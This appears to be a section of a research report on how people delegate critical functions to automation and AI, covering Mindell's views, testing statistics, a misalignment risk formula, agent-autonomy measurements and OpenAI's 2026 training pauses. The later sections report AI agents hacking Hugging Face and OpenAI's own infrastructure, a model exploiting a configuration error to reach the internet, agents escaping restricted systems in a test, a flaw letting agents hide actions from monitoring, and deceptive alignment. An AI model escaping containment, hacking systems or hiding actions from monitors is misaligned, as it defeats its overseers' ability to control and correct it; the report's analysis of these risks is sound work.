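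David Mindell, a historian and engineer at MIT, thinks that a mixture of people and machines usually works better than full automation. *Robots and us*, an MIT News article about his 2015 book *Our Robots, Ourselves*, gives his main examples. Engineers expected undersea vehicles to become fully automatic, but as communications improved, the vehicles turned out to be more useful with some human direction. Early plans for the Apollo moon missions treated astronauts as passengers, but the astronauts ended up controlling the landings with a computer's help. In the IEEE Spectrum interview *Why fully autonomous robot cars hail from the 20th century*, Mindell says that progress has no natural direction and that people choose which kind of progress they want.

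Mindell predicted in 2015 that fully driverless cars would not be the most successful kind. Waymo now carries passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel, which counts against that prediction. His broader claim, that a person remains somewhere in the network, has held up better, because Waymo employs remote staff who can advise a car that gets stuck. But one remote worker can help many cars. Airlines likewise kept pilots while cutting the cockpit crew from five to two. People can therefore remain in a system while fewer of them have a say in what it does.

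### Why people kept the jobs they kept

Much of this dispute depends on why people still do some of the work in the six functions. Better machines could take over the rest if people kept it only because the machines weren't good enough, but greater capability may not be enough to replace them if they kept it for another reason.

| What people kept | Main reason | Would a more capable machine remove the reason? |
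| --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnosing unusual faults in plants and grids | Designers couldn't automate it | Probably |
| Separating aircraft | The replacement was hard to build, and the FAA had little to gain | Partly |
| Flying airliners as a crew of two | Pilots check each other, act as a backup and take the blame | Partly, but a machine can't accept legal blame |
| Deciding what investments are for | The goals belong to the investors | No, though it could choose the investments |
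| Deciding on a nuclear launch | Nobody could undo a mistake | Only if leaders trusted it without a real attack to test it on |

These reasons are judgements, and in most cases several apply at once. But the table suggests that AI could take over much of the remaining diagnosis and planning while people still set the goals. That would be a much larger handover than in any of the six cases, because people now catch the machines' mistakes while diagnosing and planning.

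### What could speed delegation up

Each of the six functions needed its own machines, engineers and trials, but one language model can summarise market news, sort a grid operator's alarms and write software. A company that has learned to use the model for one job can try it on another at little extra cost.

AI also needs little new equipment in many workplaces, because much of what it needs was installed for earlier automation. Airlines took decades to eliminate the flight engineer's position, partly because older airliners stayed in service so long. In a modern control room, however, computers can already open breakers and move valves, so an AI system that can send the right commands needs no new motors.

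Narayanan and Kapoor reply that access to software is different from use. A study they cite found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it was involved in only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. The share of hours is two years old and has probably risen, but the distinction still matters.

AI's ability to follow ordinary language could have a larger effect, because it lets individual employees delegate their work. The FAA needed a multibillion-dollar programme to try to automate aircraft separation, whereas an employee can now hand part of her job to an AI agent by typing a request, without a contractor and perhaps without her employer's approval. An institution could therefore end up delegating much of a function without deciding to.

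Ordinary language is also less exact than the instructions earlier machines followed. "Keep the tank at 80°C" gives a controller a clear target, but "keep the plant running smoothly" could justify many actions. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to spend much more of their time specifying what they want, as companies already do when they hire outsiders to write software.

### What could slow it down

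Engineers can read the formula for a PID controller or for a grid's area control error and work out how it will respond. Nobody can do this for a large neural network, so its owners depend much more on testing. Testing is a slow way to rule out rare errors. If an agent makes a serious mistake in a fraction p of its tasks, the chance of seeing none in n independent tasks is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To be 95% confident that an AI makes a serious mistake in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks, a firm needs to see it complete about 30,000 tasks in a row without one. For a rate below 1 in 10 million, it needs about 30 million, because the number of tasks required is roughly 3 divided by the rate. The test tasks must also resemble the real ones, and strictly speaking, each new version of the model needs a new test. Developers release new versions every few months, so a regulator who insisted on this kind of evidence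 might always be assessing an old model.

Copies of a model also tend to make the same mistakes. A reactor protection system with two-out-of-four voting misses about 1 emergency in 250,000 if each of its four sensors independently fails 1% of the time. If one tenth of each sensor's failures instead come from a cause that disables all four, the system misses about 1 emergency in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.01), roughly 250 times as many. Four copies of one AI model checking one another could have the same weakness.

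These problems will slow delegation only where somebody demands evidence and can refuse. Nuclear regulators do this, but nobody does it for most office work. AI may therefore spread quickly through the reports, software and forecasts that critical functions depend on, while regulators keep it away from the final controls. Shanahan, for example, worries that a president could unknowingly act on an assessment that used a language model.

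### Machines with aims of their own

None of the machines in the six cases had aims of its own. MCAS pushed the plane's nose down because a sensor reading was wrong, and Knight's router kept trading because a counter was missing. The cases are therefore evidence about whether people hand over control, but not about whether an AI system that receives control will be misaligned.

A simple formula separates the two questions. For the kind of catastrophe in which people delegate to a misaligned system,

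P(catastrophe) = P(D) × P(M | D) × P(F | D and M)

Suppose catastrophe happens if people delegate critical functions to AI, the AI is misaligned, and people fail to correct it in time. Suppose also that the chance of delegation is 75%, the estimate from five hand-overs in six cases, and that people always fail to correct a misaligned system. The chance of catastrophe is then 0.75% if the chance of misalignment is 1%, and 37.5% if it is 50%. We can't use the history of automation to narrow this fiftyfold range.

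The six cases give some evidence about correcting automated systems, but it may be too encouraging. The crew on the Lion Air aircraft's second-to-last flight stopped MCAS from pushing the nose down by switching off the motor it used, whereas an AI system with aims of its own might look for another way to achieve them.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that ordinary caution would catch most misaligned systems, because organisations try a system on less important work before trusting it with consequential decisions. For example, they would not give a more important job to a robot that stole paperclips when asked to fetch them quickly. Such trials should catch systems that misunderstand instructions, but they might miss *deceptive alignment*, in which a system behaves well until it has enough power to do otherwise. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that an engineering problem and note that developers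 can inspect a system's internal workings. The six cases can't show whether they are right, because none of those machines could recognise a test and behave differently in it.

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes a version of the danger that doesn't require any single AI system to be misaligned. Each system could do what its owner asked while companies and governments came to depend less on people and served them less well. Precedents for delegation are more directly relevant to this version. But this version also depends on how institutions treat people they no longer need, and the six cases provide little evidence about that.

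### How much autonomy people give AI agents

Some of the best public measurements come from software development. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers use of the company's own models in late 2025 and early 2026. Its coding agent, Claude Code, asks the user to approve each action unless the user changes the settings. New users let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, a share that rose to over 40% among users who had completed about 750 sessions.

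The experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work Claude Code does before stopping or being interrupted.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions beforehand to stepping in when something goes wrong, or in this report's terms, from in the loop to on the loop. But the comparison may exaggerate how much individual users changed, since people who disliked the tool probably gave up long before their 750th session.

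The longest 0.1% of turns, or stretches of independent work, lasted at least about 25 minutes in October 2025 and at least about 45 minutes in January 2026. The typical turn stayed at around 45 seconds. The length of the longest turns didn't jump when Anthropic released new models, so better models probably weren't the only cause of the increase. Anthropic concludes that its models could already handle more autonomy than people give them. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that use lags behind capability. It also means that delegation could increase for a while without any new invention.

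Anthropic also studied nearly a million *tool calls* (single actions such as running code or sending a message) by agents that customers had built on its models. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, which is a looser standard than requiring approval before every action. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions. People were less involved in complex tasks, which are harder to supervise. They were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex ones.

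These figures describe one company's customers, and nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering. Claude classified the actions, and Anthropic couldn't always tell whether an action was real or part of a test, or whether someone reviewed it later. The UK financial firms in the Bank of England's survey were much more cautious, with about 2% giving agents broad autonomy. This fits the idea that people delegate faster when errors are easy to fix, although the two studies measured different things.

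Capable AI agents can still often need human help. When OpenAI's agents succeeded at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of those successes needed at least one human intervention, according to company figures reported in Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI twice stopped some of its most advanced work in 2026, a limited test of whether an AI developer can reverse course. In July its agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 20 July, according to Help Net Security, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its own research infrastructure and shut down a service it used for training.

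OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. At that point, OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned training run, and many other workloads were waiting to move to more secure systems. But OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* says the company had not stopped all research, training or products. The company said the new security had caused great cost and delay. Experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) estimated that just the computing power for investigating the hack had cost $4 million to $15 million.

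In September a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training and internal use of its most capable models. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted systems. Some reached the live internet, according to a company statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and resumed on 1 October after an 11-day pause, which would mean it began on 20 September. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the original incident to 2 September, so either OpenAI waited more than two weeks to pause or NDTV's date is wrong.

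When training resumed, OpenAI barred its frontier models from the internet. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported further weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

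The pauses resemble the grounding of the 737 MAX, when regulators withdrew a system and let it return with less authority. They show that a developer will sometimes accept expensive delays. But OpenAI kept its customer products running, so the pauses don't show whether a bank or grid operator that depended on AI could manage without it. They also give little evidence about whether people could do the work by hand, because OpenAI mostly postponed it.

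OpenAI's new safeguards also rely on more automation. Automated monitors look for signs of unauthorised access or other dangerous behaviour, using about 20% as much computing power as the activity they check. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert is false, a rule Knight Capital didn't have. But OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. A future pause might then have to leave some advanced AI running to protect the company from the rest.

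### A forecast for one function

Operators in chemical plants still adjust some valves and set points by hand. ENEOS Materials adopted a learned controller for such work in 2023. If that counts as the first routine use, past cases of automation give very different dates for when learned controllers will do half of this work, because the time from first routine use to that share varied widely.

| Precedent | Time from first routine use to half | Date for chemical plants |
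| --- | --- | --- |
| TCAS on airliners | At most about 6 years | 2029 or earlier |
| Telephone switching, from AT&T's first installation | About 17 years | About 2040 |
| Matching NYSE-listed shares, from Toronto's first system | About 30 years | About 2053 |
| Telephone switching, from the first automatic exchange | About 44 years | About 2067 |
| Separating aircraft | Never, so far | No date |

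The forecast assumes that one distillation column counts as a real start, and that if learned controllers spread at all, they will spread at a pace within this range. It also counts every adjustment equally, although some matter far more than others. It treats telephone switching as comparable, even though a wrong number does much less harm than a chemical leak.

Turning the table into a probability requires more guesses. Machines took over a main task in four of the six cases, which gave an average estimate of 0.63 for the chance of a hand-over. If every interval from 6 to 44 years is equally likely, the chance that learned controllers will do half the work by 2036 is

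0.63 × (13 − 6) / (44 − 6) ≈ 0.12

It is equally reasonable to assume that doubling the interval matters the same amount anywhere in the range, so that 6 to 12 years is as likely as 12 to 24. The result is then

0.63 × ln(13/6) / ln(44/6) ≈ 0.24

We can't tell from the six cases which assumption is better, yet choosing one over the other doubles the estimate. Replacing 0.63 with the ends of its 90% interval, 0.34 and 0.87, widens the range to 6–34%.

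Extrapolating from coding agents would give a much earlier date. Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, and within about a year its experienced users were letting it run without approval in over 40% of sessions. At that pace, learned controllers would have been making nearly half of these adjustments by about 2024, but Yokogawa's reports of individual projects contain no evidence that they were.

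A rule requiring learned controllers would narrow the forecast considerably. Machines were doing half the work within about two years of Regulation NMS and within about four years of the TCAS rule. If a similar rule for chemical plants came in 2030, these precedents suggest that learned controllers would be doing half the work there by about 2032 to 2034, provided that regulators had found a way to certify them and plant owners could meet the deadline.
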